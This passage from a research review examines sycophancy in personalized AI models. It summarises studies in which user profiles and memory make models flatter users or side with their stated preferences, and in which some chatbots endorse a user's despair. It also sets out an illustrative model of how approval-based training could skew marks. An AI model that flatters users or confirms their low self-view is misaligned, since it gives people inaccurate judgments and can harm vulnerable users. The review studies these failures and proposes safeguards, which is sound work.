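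The models also agreed more with users who didn't seem to want disagreement. Without a profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who sounded defensive or wanted validation, compared with 16.6% when the signals were mixed and 14.0% when the user invited criticism. These differences come from the wording of the message, so they would occur even with a first-time user. Human raters showed a broadly similar bias when they chose between replies.

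Knowing more about the user did not widen this gap. After a long conversation with the same persona, the agreement rates were 34.3%, 18.8% and 16.8%. The rate hardly changed for the users who least wanted to hear an objection, and rose by two or three points for the others.

### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real chats. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges asked a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini their everyday questions, sending about 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models about ten disputes adapted from Reddit posts in which the forum had found the poster at fault. Each question ended with a version of "Was I wrong?", and a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

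The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that a language model had condensed from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
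| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

These changes are less precise than they look. In Jain and colleagues' regression, the estimates describe students who were neither men nor liberal, a group of only eight among the 38 students. The estimates for other students did not differ significantly, but a study this small could easily miss real differences.

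The memory profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user, but the experiment can't settle this because no model received the profile without the instruction.

Some of the increase did not depend on information about the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations with no personal details raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The students' own conversations had about the same effect in the first two models but a clearly larger one, 25 points, in Llama 4 Scout. Long input alone may make some models more sycophantic.

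The researchers also checked whether models agreed more with students whose personalities they could describe more accurately. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each wrote a description of the student's personality, and the student rated its accuracy. Higher ratings did not predict more sycophantic advice.

When the same two models explained government policies, however, their replies moved towards a student's political views only if the model could describe those views. On a four-point scale, students whose views a model described very accurately rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own position than did students whose views it couldn't infer. Part of this gap may reflect generous raters, since the same students judged both the descriptions and the explanations. But it makes sense that a model would need to know someone's political views to repeat them, even though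 it can excuse their behaviour without knowing them.

### Warmer replies that can still be critical

A model can become warmer without becoming less critical. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) measured warmth and criticism separately in nine models. They created 500 personas by randomly combining demographic details, personality traits and levels of intelligence, and added one to each question without telling the model how to use it. Another language model then compared the reply with one written without a persona. A result of 50% would mean the persona made no difference.

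| Task | Quality compared | Reply with persona showed more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit disputes | Emotional validation | 63.8% |
| Reddit disputes | Blame placed on the user | 50.3% |
| Personal advice | Emotional validation | 65.8% |
| Personal advice | Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% |
| Debate | Openness to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

The models became more sympathetic both in the disputes and when giving advice. They blamed the user just as much in the disputes, and when giving advice they were more likely to question how the user saw the problem. For instance, if a student asks how to write faster and the profile describes someone disorganized, a model might suggest that planning is the real difficulty.

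Kelley and Riedl attribute the pattern to the model's role. As an adviser, it uses personal details to diagnose the problem, and as a peer in a debate, it uses them to get along with the user. This explanation is plausible, but they did not ask the same question in both roles, and they used different measures. "Openness" in the debates included cautious wording and questions, so a model could score higher without conceding anything.

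The loss of independence appeared smaller in a longer test. Over ten rounds of argument with Qwen3 235B, a persona alone did not make the model abandon its position significantly more often. The model gave way more when the opponent argued from personal experience, but this condition changed the arguments as well as the information about the user. On multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy, personas did not systematically make the models agree with users' wrong answers.

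### When the profile contains a preference

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. They gave 13 models a user profile, passages retrieved from earlier conversations, both or neither. Each profile had ten entries, including age, profession, physical and mental health, emotional state and a stated preference. A language model then scored each reply for resistance to sycophancy, where 100 means no drift towards the user's preferences.

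The average score across the 13 models was 87 without context, 67 with retrieved conversations, 31 with a profile and 25 with both. GPT-5.4's score fell from 76.2 to 10.3 with a profile.

Some of this drift may be harmless, since recommendations should change with the user's tastes. Factors other than the profile also affect the score, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 49.0 without one.

In a follow-up test, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies and repeated each with 20 different sets of user information. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three-quarters of the users received a sycophantic reply. Only 5.5% of the questions produced sycophantic replies for a quarter of the users or fewer. The true share of user-specific cases is probably higher, because selecting questions that had already produced sycophancy favours those that produce it for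 nearly everyone.

The researchers also reversed the preference in the profile, and 94.8% of the replies reversed too. So the models tended to take whichever side the profile showed the user was on. The profile changed what the models agreed with, which is different from making them agree more with susceptible people.

The models sometimes brought up emotional details without being asked. One student, whose profile mentioned mild anxiety and a new baby, asked for a plain explanation of a balance sheet. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained it, then added a note about her money worries and lack of sleep and suggested counselling. This shows that a model can act on signs of vulnerability even when they are irrelevant to the question, though the response wasn't flattery.

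### Why the results differ

In all three studies that compared the two, a short description of the user affected flattery more than a long record of what the user had said in most models. Llama 4 Scout was the clearest exception. A description puts the most useful facts close to the question instead of scattering them among unrelated topics such as recipes and homework, as a long history does.

The results conflict on whether a profile has to be relevant to make a model more flattering. In the Meta experiment, another persona's profile barely changed inappropriate agreement. Similarly, random personas in Kelley and Riedl's Reddit results made replies warmer without reducing the blame. But the memory profiles in the student study had no particular connection to the disputes either, and they made three of the five models much less likely to mention any wrongdoing. The most obvious difference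 is the instruction to personalize. If that instruction is the cause, developers could avoid much of the problem by rewording a prompt.

Results for recent models also conflict. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with the students' profiles, but its successor GPT-5.4 moved strongly towards the preferences in the profiles that Wang and colleagues used. Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed in the Meta experiment, while the related Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 49.0 to 1.2 in the other experiment. Because both the models and the tests differ, these results don't show whether the problem is getting worse, only that a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

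Three of the four studies relied wholly or partly on invented users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues expect their results to overstate the effect in ordinary use, because they wrote their questions to suit personas that express preferences more clearly and consistently than real people do. Kelley and Riedl drew each trait independently, although real traits tend to be correlated. Wang and colleagues based some profiles on real Reddit posts, but kept only those in which they could fill in all ten entries.

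Real stored memories are more fragmentary than typical personas. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines 7,051 entries from ChatGPT's memory and classes 2,899 of them as health disclosures. Its anonymized examples include a competitive swimmer adjusting a training plan and a person tracking a methadone clinic's opening hours. A model would have to piece together a personality from many such facts. But some are more revealing than anything in a typical persona, so real profiles could be less informative about most users and very informative about a few.

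Invented users also can't react to flattery as real people do. A real person who dislikes it may complain, switch assistants or delete the memory, while someone who enjoys it may add more material to the profile. The simulated opponents in the ten-round debates answered each reply, but they only argued, as instructed. None of the four studies tracked how a real user's reaction to flattery changed the model's later replies.

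### Did anyone vary the user's self-esteem?

None of the four studies varied self-esteem in the profile. Jain and colleagues did not measure their students' self-esteem. Some users in the Meta messages had inflated or unduly low opinions of themselves, but the researchers did not compare profiles that differed only in self-esteem. Wang and colleagues included mood and mental health, which are related to self-esteem but distinct from it. Kelley and Riedl gave their personas high or low neuroticism but combined the results because they wanted to know the effect of having any profile.

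In one test, Kelley and Riedl came close to measuring need for approval by having a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each persona would want validation. In the debates, personas with higher ratings were more likely to receive a reply that was more open than the one written without a persona. Models can evidently adjust to a description of someone who seems to want approval.

However, the persona descriptions made the traits fairly obvious, and the rating instructions assumed, perhaps wrongly, that agreeable and emotionally intelligent people prefer validation. In the live chats that Cheng and colleagues studied, approval seemed, if anything, to give a smaller boost to agreeable people's intention to return than to other people's. A model that acts on this assumption could give extra validation to users who have little need for it.

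It is therefore unclear how a model would respond to a profile describing low self-esteem. The model might become more encouraging, like the adults who gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. It might also adopt the user's low opinion of their own work.

### Can a model tell who needs approval?

Real users seldom give an assistant a summary of their personality, so the system would have to infer it. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort each person into one of three levels on each Big Five trait. The model did better than chance in several cases. Its accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline in conversations about relationships and personal reflection.

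Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that accuracy reached up to 61%, and that the system was particularly good at predicting agreeableness and emotional stability. If the three levels of each trait were equally common, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The 61% is the best result among many combinations of traits and topics, so typical accuracy is lower.

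Studies that correlate models' personality estimates with people's own questionnaire answers have found similar results. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), the average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot steered the conversation towards personality, but only 0.22 in more natural conversation. *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* found correlations between 0.18 and 0.31 from Facebook posts, with the lowest for neuroticism, the trait closest to low self-esteem.

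More text may not solve the problem. Desmarais reports that longer chat histories improved accuracy, but Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found no such improvement for individual traits in 555 interviews.

Suppose a system could infer self-esteem from natural chats about as well as systems infer the average personality trait (a correlation of 0.22), and it flagged the 10% of users with the lowest estimates.

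| Correlation between estimate and true self-esteem | Flagged users who really are in the lowest tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 (random guessing) | 10% |
| 0.22 (natural conversation) | 18% |
| 0.44 (conversation steered towards personality) | 29% |

These figures assume that both the estimates and true self-esteem are normally distributed. Even in the best case, about seven in ten flags would be mistaken. With a correlation of 0.22, the flag would be about twice as common among users in the lowest tenth as among everyone else. That is far below the 49 times needed for a harmful reply to produce a net gain in the earlier example of gameable users, though mild flattery needs a much smaller ratio.

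Self-esteem has received less attention. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026) reports significant correlations for most of the models tested, using a well-being scale on which self-acceptance is one of six parts. *Self-Esteem Assessment Based on Self-Introduction* (2025) describes an automated method for estimating students' self-esteem from how they introduce themselves. Both rely on people speaking freely or talking about themselves, whereas a chatbot user may only be asking for help with a spreadsheet.

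An assistant may not need to infer a trait if users reveal the relevant facts themselves. Zaman and Garimella's *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. A student who writes "I'm hopeless at essays" tells the assistant more about how they see themselves as a writer than a personality estimate could.

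When a model has to guess a user's traits, its mistakes may follow stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then asked a model to infer age, gender and country for 1,057 people. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group, where 1 is perfect. It misidentified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical topics with men, and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A model that guessed at self-esteem in the same way might mistake politeness for insecurity, reassuring people who had only apologized for asking and overlooking self-critical people who write confidently.

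## Could a personalized assistant exploit self-critical users by criticising them?

In theory it could. A user who believes "I am useless" may find a low assessment more convincing than a fair one, so training on that user's approval might teach an assistant to underrate their work. In tests so far, chatbots more often seem to reassure people too much, although some go along with a user's despair. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' training experiments rewarded endorsement rather than criticism, so the argument for this risk relies on a simple model and some indirect evidence.

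### The mark a user likes best

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose an assistant gives an essay a mark f from 0 to 10, and the student's approval of that mark is

approval = w·f − k(f − s)²

Here s is the mark the student would give the essay, w is the pull of praise, and k is the pull of consistency. The first term rises with every extra point of praise. The second subtracts more and more approval as the mark moves away from the student's own view, in either direction. Approval peaks where its slope, w − 2k(f − s), is zero, so the best-liked mark is

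f* = s + w/(2k)

This formula contains no term for the true merit of the essay.

Two students write essays that both deserve a 6. One would give their own essay an 8 and the other a 3. If w = 1 and k = 0.25, each student most likes a mark 2 points above the one they would give themselves. If haste lowers k to 0.1, they most like a mark 5 points above it.

| Both essays deserve a 6 | Confident student (self-view 8) | Self-critical student (self-view 3) |
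|---|---|---|
| One shared mark, considered ratings | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Personal mark, considered ratings | 10 | 5 |
| Personal mark, quick ratings | 10 (the formula gives 13) | 8 |

The shared mark is the average of the two self-views plus 2, and it flatters both students. Personal marks flatter the confident student much more, while the other student's mark goes from 1.5 points too high to 1 point too low. This lower mark is more accurate, but it partly confirms the student's doubts.

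An assistant trained on a self-critical student's quick ratings would learn to flatter the student, while one trained on considered ratings would learn to be slightly harsh. This assumes that the student prefers flattery when rating in haste, an assumption based on experiments in which distracted people with negative self-views chose the flattering partner.

The model also indicates how strongly training would push the assistant away from an accurate mark. A mark other than the student's favourite lowers approval by k(f − f*)², so an accurate 6 loses 4 points with the confident student but only 0.25 with the self-critical one. If these differences work like differences in a reward model's scores, the confident student would choose the 10 over the 6 about 98% of the time, while the self-critical student would choose the 5 over the 6 only about 56% of the time.

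The pressure to score too low is much greater when a user's view of themselves is closer to "I am useless". A student who would give the same essay a 1 likes a score of 3 best, and would choose it over the accurate 6 about 90% of the time.

Self-criticism alone doesn't lead to harsh marks. The best-liked mark is below the essay's true merit only if the student underrates the essay by more than w/(2k), or 2 points with considered ratings. A student who thinks an essay deserves a 3, and is right, would get a 5, which is flattery even though it may feel like criticism to someone used to higher marks.

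### How the model could be wrong

The model treats a self-view as fixed. If each mark instead moved the self-critical student's view a tenth of the way towards that mark, the first mark of 5 would raise the self-view from 3 to 3.2, and the next mark would be 5.2. The sixth mark would be an accurate 6, and after that the assistant would begin to flatter. The harshness would be temporary unless the student resisted every favourable mark, as self-verification theory predicts for people who are certain about their faults.

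As long as praise has some appeal, the model also never produces a mark below the student's own. The model therefore describes an assistant that fails to correct a student's low opinion, which is less harmful than making that opinion worse.

The strength of the pull of consistency is also uncertain. In the 1987 experiment by Swann and colleagues, even students with negative self-views liked the critic less than the person who praised them. If a thumbs-up mostly records liking, k is small and the assistant will flatter nearly everyone.

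Side-by-side comparisons might also train a harsher assistant for self-critical users than separate ratings would. In Kwang and Swann's meta-analysis, people preferred feedback that matched their self-view over praise only when they had to choose one kind instead of rating each. However, those studies asked people what they wanted to read, and users judge an assistant's reply after reading it, so the finding may not apply.

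Finally, suppose the students can see from the essay itself that it deserves a 6, and dislike departures from that mark as much as departures from their self-view. This subtracts a further k(f − 6)² from the approval formula, and the best-liked marks become 8 for the confident student and 5.5 for the self-critical one, both closer to the deserved mark than before. The danger is greatest where users can't judge the work themselves, or don't trust their own judgment.

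### Do assistants adopt a user's low opinion?

Assistants have long adjusted their criticism to suit the user. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions. The feedback was more positive when the user said they liked or had written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it.

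A self-critical student who submits their own essay and calls it terrible sends both signals at once. The experiment tested these statements separately, so it doesn't show which would have the stronger effect.

Stored preferences can also reverse an assistant's reply, as Wang, Wu and colleagues found in their profile tests. A stored note that a user thinks little of their writing might have the same effect, but a belief about one's own worth is very different from a preference for one option over another.

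Bhattacharjee and colleagues come closer, because their definition of sycophancy includes endorsing an unduly low self-belief as well as an inflated one. About a fifth of their test messages were about users' beliefs about themselves. But the instructions for writing the messages suggested forms of pressure that mostly suit people who think well of themselves, such as stretching their expertise to a new field or relying on their good deeds. The overall rates are therefore a poor guide to how models treat users who put themselves down. In one of the datasets, human raters preferred less agreeable replies to unsupported claims about the self, but this category also includes both inflated and unduly low beliefs.

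### Despair in mental-health tests

Mental-health researchers test negative self-beliefs more directly. They often describe these beliefs as cognitive distortions, which are habits of thought that make a situation seem worse than the evidence supports. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) gives the example "I feel useless, so I am useless", which treats a feeling as a fact. A good reply can accept that the person feels useless and still question whether they are.

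In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who varied across five psychological vulnerabilities and six aims. One user was depressed and wanted the chatbot to confirm that they were a burden and that nothing would improve. The simulated user pressed this view for up to ten turns without revealing its aim, and another model scored the chatbot's replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

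Across nine chatbots, depression produced more concerning replies than obsessive-compulsive disorder but fewer than psychosis or mania. Requests to validate a belief also ranked in the middle of the six aims. Both averages combine self-critical users with others, so they don't measure how often chatbots agree that someone is worthless.

Scores differed greatly between chatbots. Across all the simulated users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, and GPT-5 was next at 3.02. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except in the Grok family. These models are no longer the latest, and the researchers tested them through the API, without the memory that a consumer app might add.

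The harms in conversations with depressed users tended towards dependence, avoidance and too much reassurance, whereas those with manic or psychotic users tended towards stigma and harm to others. When a chatbot fails a depressed person by kindly telling them to cancel their plans and rest, the harm is closer to ordinary flattery than to exploitation by criticism.

Even so, a chatbot can end up agreeing with a user's despair. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) examined simulated therapy sessions in which the patient had deteriorated severely, and found that the main cause was co-rumination, which means repeatedly going over bad feelings without looking for a way forward. In one case the AI adopted the patient's metaphors and eventually supported the belief that their mind was a machine designed for suffering. The researchers selected these transcripts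 because the sessions had gone badly, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't indicate how common it is.

Agreement of this kind doesn't have to sound harsh. In an exchange from *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a user is angry at themselves for not coping better. The unmodified model asks whether they would be so critical of a friend. A version the researchers altered to behave harmfully offers comfort instead: "You're supposed to be weak, and vulnerable, and broken."

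That reply is gentle but accepts the user's worst view of themselves. The student in the essay example could similarly be told, "Not everyone is meant to be a writer, and that's fine." Testing only for rudeness would not catch such replies.

In chat logs from people who reported psychological harm, the documented error is mostly overrating the user. Moore and colleagues found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. But people who came to believe they had made great discoveries are easier to recognize as victims of a chatbot than people whose low opinion of themselves it didn't challenge. People in the second group may never connect the chatbot with how they feel, and so may never report harm.

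### When knowing about a problem makes a model more careful

A profile can protect a vulnerable user. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum. The models answered every question both without a biography of the user and with each of 16 short biographies. Another model scored the replies on seven risks, including reinforcing negative self-beliefs.

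Biographies that disclosed an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Replies became less likely to reinforce negative self-beliefs, and they improved on every other risk except stereotyped views of eating disorders. If the models simply moved towards whatever the user believed, they would have become more likely to reinforce negative self-beliefs.

The benefit seems to have come from disclosing the disorder. Biographies raised scores by only 6 to 8 points overall, and about 70% of them mentioned the disorder, so those that didn't can have helped little, if at all. The models also gave safer replies to users with a low body mass index, who fit the popular picture of the illness, than to those with a high one. The gap was about 15 points in two models and 25 in the third.

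A profile that mentions a diagnosis may trigger a model's safety training, but ordinary self-criticism, such as "thinks her essays are bad", looks like a harmless fact about a student. The models in this study also had not been trained on these users' approval, which is the pressure the illustrative model describes.

### Criticism, or praise they can believe?

Self-critical users may want feedback they can believe rather than harshness itself, and may choose criticism only when the alternative is praise that seems false. In the earlier think-aloud study, people with negative self-views who chose a critic mostly wanted someone whose opinion made sense to them.

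The experiment by van Schie and colleagues supports this reading. Praise put off the students with more negative self-views, but they felt no closer to the panel member who mostly criticised them. Hearing words that matched their self-view did not improve their mood, although it did for students with more positive self-views. The study was small and could have missed a modest attraction to the critic. Still, an assistant that switched from praise to criticism would not have won these students over.

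People's reactions to AI encouragement are similarly mixed. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about something stressful. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person from a more constructive viewpoint. Afterwards, participants' negative feelings fell by 0.61 points on a five-point scale, but they rated the text 1.29 points less true to their current selves.

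This resembles the conflict between thought and feeling in the 1987 experiment. One participant found the result so positive that it made "my dark side seem even darker". Another wanted more comfort, such as being told that he had already done well.

The study had no comparison group, so negative feelings might have faded anyway after participants finished writing. Some participants found the style robotic or too grand, and a rewrite by anyone else might also have felt less like their own. No participants reported a current mental-health diagnosis, and the researchers did not measure self-esteem.

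Accounts from people with mental-health problems suggest that indiscriminate encouragement is hard to believe. One person quoted in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which includes people with suicidal thoughts, called a chatbot's praise for managing to eat a slice of toast "empty affirmation". Another described the chatbot as a machine that validated everything they said.

By contrast, some participants in *A Conditional Companion* (2026) felt that ChatGPT had helped them see themselves less negatively by reminding them of their accomplishments and roles. Such reminders give users evidence they can check, unlike praise from a chatbot that praises everything. The difference isn't simply between true and false praise, since eating toast may be a real achievement for someone who is very ill.

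These are small groups of people describing their own experience, and those whom a chatbot helped may already have been less distressed. If the pattern holds, though, an assistant could earn a self-critical user's approval by replying fairly and giving its reasons. In the illustrative model, specific evidence would strengthen the term that pulls marks towards true merit. The self-critical student might reject both "superb essay" and "confused from start to finish" but accept "your second paragraph answers the main objection".

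The risk from personalization depends on which reading is right. If self-critical users want their low opinion of themselves confirmed, an assistant that learns from their ratings would keep marking their work too low. If they want credible feedback, their ratings would reward accuracy, and they might be safer with a personal assistant than with one trained on everyone's approval. Testing this requires ratings from people whose self-views are known and whose work is better than they think. None of these studies of AI encouragement collected such ratings.

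### Who asks for harsh feedback?

Many users tell an assistant to be brutal or to stop being nice. Low self-esteem may be one reason, but workplace research suggests that holding oneself to high standards may be another. *Why Do I Seek Negative Feedback?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 216 employees in China twice, two weeks apart. Employees who constantly compared themselves with high standards tended to be more self-critical, and self-critical employees more often asked where they were falling short.

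Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. Self-critical employees may want to confirm a poor opinion of themselves, or they may want to do better work. The survey can't distinguish between these because it didn't measure self-esteem or record how people used the feedback they received. The same questionnaire measured self-criticism and feedback-seeking, so someone's mood that day could have influenced both results. Asking a manager about one's weaknesses is also not the same as asking for hostility.

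Chatbot users may also ask for harshness because they expect flattery. A confident student who knows that the assistant adds 2 points to every essay may demand brutal honesty to get an accurate 6. If the assistant takes the request literally and invents faults to justify a 4, it is still sacrificing accuracy to tell the student what they seem to want.

A request for harsh feedback would be weak evidence of low self-esteem even if self-critical people made it more often. Suppose 30% of users have negative self-views, and 10% of them ask for harsh feedback, compared with 5% of everyone else. Self-critical users would make up only 46% of those who ask. An assistant that treated every such request as a request for reassurance would be wrong more than half the time, and would irritate people who wanted their mistakes pointed out.

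An assistant that stores a request for blunt criticism may also apply it in the wrong conversation. A student might ask for blunt comments on a draft in the afternoon, then write that night about a failed exam, convinced they are stupid. If the assistant has saved the first request as a general preference for harshness, it could agree with the student when agreeing would do the most damage.

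## How could an assistant adapt to people without exploiting them?

An assistant can adapt its explanations to each user without flattering them if it first forms its judgment independently of what the user wants to hear. Several designs could bring assistants closer to this, but researchers have tested few of them on the people most at risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models not to flatter, while the law mostly does not restrict ordinary flattery of adults.

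### Why adapt at all?

A single style fails many people, and Cristina Gârbacea argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the mismatches add up for users whose tastes are unusual in several ways. If 60% of people shared the majority taste on each of formality, detail and directness, and the three tastes were unrelated, only 22% would want the majority style on all three.

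For example, in the virtual-reality experiment, modest praise had opposite effects on children with lower and higher self-esteem, so no single amount of praise would have suited both groups.

Gârbacea also argues that users have a right to decide how an assistant treats them. The people who rate replies are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, so a shared model imposes their manners on everyone else.

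The evidence that personalization helps people is weaker than the argument for it. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on the LaMP benchmark, which mainly tests whether a model can match what a user wrote or chose before. A model could do well on it by copying a user's bad judgment. Gârbacea also describes personalization as helping some users without making others worse off. That may be true of formality, but the earlier training example showed that it isn't true of flattery.

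Gârbacea's answer to such risks is "bounded personalization", which sorts an assistant's behaviour into three categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free to adapt | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Adapt only with safeguards | Questions of value, sensitive content, vulnerable people, emotional situations |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

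Feedback on an essay can belong to all three categories at once. The assistant may adapt its tone, the student may be vulnerable, and whether one shopkeeper's remark supports a claim about shop income is a matter of fact. Gârbacea also counts emphasis among the things an assistant may adapt, but emphasis can mislead even when every statement is true. If the assistant writes four sentences about the clear opening and half a sentence about the missing evidence, the student may conclude that the essay is nearly finished.

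### Fix the verdict before choosing the tone

A developer could separate assessing a student's essay from writing the reply. The assistant would first list the essay's main strengths and faults using only the essay and the marking criteria, without any information about the student's feelings or preferences. It would then use that list and the student's profile to write the reply. A final check would confirm that the reply still includes every serious fault and keeps it prominent.

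Some evidence suggests that a model can become warmer without judging users more leniently. Kelley and Riedl found that personas made models more sympathetic in Reddit disputes without reducing the blame they placed on the user. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm reduced their accuracy and increased their sycophancy. A developer who wants a gentle tone might therefore do better to add it in a separate step than to train the whole model to be warm.

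The design could fail people who hear a gentle tone as approval. Cheng and colleagues noted that people often take even neutral replies as approval. A gentle reply is even easier to misread. A simple test would be to ask users, after they read the reply, to name the most serious problem with their work. If users who receive the gentle version can't name it, the tone has changed what they understood.

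The design also depends on an accurate initial assessment. If the model generally overrates essays, every student will receive an inflated verdict, even if the tone differs.

### Praise that self-critical people can accept

Self-critical people can benefit from a true compliment if they work out its meaning themselves. Denise Marigold, John Holmes and Michael Ross showed this in three experiments with students in romantic relationships. Each student recalled a compliment from their partner. Some then described details such as where they were and what they were wearing. Others received an instruction that took the compliment's importance for granted: "Explain why your partner admired you. Describe what it meant to you". They also had to describe what the compliment signified for the relationship.

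In the third experiment, another group had to consider whether the compliment was meaningful. The table shows how secure students felt in their relationships on a seven-point scale, estimated at one standard deviation below and above average self-esteem.

| Instruction | Low self-esteem, second experiment | High self-esteem, second experiment | Low self-esteem, third experiment | High self-esteem, third experiment |
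|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 5.24 | 6.18 | 4.96 | 5.82 |
| Describe the details | 5.04 | 5.94 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Explain what it meant | 6.23 | 5.93 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| Consider whether it meant anything | Not tested | Not tested | 5.33 | 6.25 |

Explaining the meaning brought students with low self-esteem up to the level of the others. Two weeks later, those in the second experiment still averaged 6.34, compared with 5.49 for those given no special instruction. Partners also noticed better behaviour from these students two weeks after the exercise (Marigold, 2008, *Overcoming acceptance insensitivity*).

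Marigold and colleagues contrast this with studies in which researchers told people they had a good quality. In one, people with low self-esteem felt less secure in their relationships after hearing they were highly considerate. A broad label may prompt them to search for times when it wasn't true. In the compliment experiments, students began with one real event and drew the larger conclusion themselves.

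The experiments were small, with 27 to 49 students per condition in the second and third. The researchers excluded Asian students from the first two analyses after noticing that they scored lower on self-esteem, and recruited none for the third. They report that including those students made the results of the first two experiments weaker, though generally in the same direction.

Applying the method to an assistant takes a further leap. A partner's compliment matters because the partner's love matters, and a chatbot that asked what its praise meant for "our relationship" would be encouraging a false belief. The idea that might carry over is to name one real success and have the user explain it. For the student who wrote about closing the town centre to cars and says "I'm hopeless at essays", a reply might read:

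> Your first paragraph clearly says what you want the town to do, and the later paragraphs come in a sensible order. The weak point is the claim that shops would earn more, because one shopkeeper's remark can't support it. Sales figures from a town that has already closed its centre to cars would be better evidence. You also need a paragraph on deliveries. Before you start it, you could write a sentence or two about how you ordered your paragraphs, then use the same approach to decide where deliveries should go.

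The reply praises two things the student can check. It doesn't call the student a good writer, which the student would dispute, or argue about the word "hopeless". It ends by asking the student how they did something right, much as the successful instruction in the experiments did, and gives them a use for the answer. For a confident student, the assistant could give the same two criticisms but start with the shop income problem and leave out the final exercise.

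This technique would also be a powerful way to flatter. It worked in the experiments because the instruction discouraged students from questioning how much the compliment meant. Those doubts were mistaken, since their partners generally did value them. If an assistant used the same wording to praise a badly organized essay, it would bypass the scepticism that protects self-critical people from false praise. An assistant should use this technique only for strengths it identified before it knew anything about the student's self-esteem.

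No experiment has tested this with AI feedback. Researchers could give students the reply above with and without its last sentence and compare how well they revise.

### Leave the profile out of judgments

An assistant could ignore stored information about a user whenever the user asks for an assessment, such as a mark for an essay or an opinion on a quarrel. It would still use that information to plan a trip or choose examples.

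In the Meta experiment, withholding a matching profile would have removed roughly a quarter of the inappropriate agreement. The rest came from the message itself and from the model's general tendencies. The benefit would be larger for models whose answers depend strongly on profiles.

Withholding a user's whole profile from the model could hurt people whom the profile protects. The model gave safer replies to questions about eating disorders when the user's profile listed one. A developer could keep facts about health and safety available and hide the user's opinions, tastes and past reactions to criticism. Some facts would be hard to sort. A note that the user "was upset by feedback last week" could help an assistant notice distress, or it could lead the assistant to hide faults in the user's work.

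A fair assessment should also consider some facts about the person, since the praise their work deserves depends partly on their experience. But experience should affect only how impressive the work is for that person. The shop income claim needs the same evidence whether the user is a beginner or a professional.

### Ask for ratings at a better time, or ask a better question

A user's first reaction to a reply is a poor guide to its value, so developers could collect ratings later or ask people to think before rating. Delay alone may backfire, since the department store's flattery persuaded more people after three days than it did immediately.

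The three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives another reason for doubt. After each session, people with the affirming assistant rated the conversation as more helpful than the other groups did and were more inclined to follow its advice. They also felt increasingly understood. A developer who asked after three weeks whether users liked the assistant would have received a positive answer. The slight drop in satisfaction appeared only when the researchers asked about users' contact with other people.

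Asking users about results would probably be more informative than asking them later whether they liked the response. A week after the essay feedback, the assistant could ask what the student changed and what the teacher thought, then ask which comments had been useful. Few users would answer, though, and those whose essays went badly might be the least likely to. Results are even harder to judge for personal advice, such as how to apologize to a sister-in-law, because no one grades the outcome.

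Asking people to reflect could also disadvantage self-critical users. In the earlier illustrative model, these users favored flattery when they rated hastily and marks that were slightly too low when they rated after reflection. A developer would need some outside standard, such as a teacher's mark, to notice either error.

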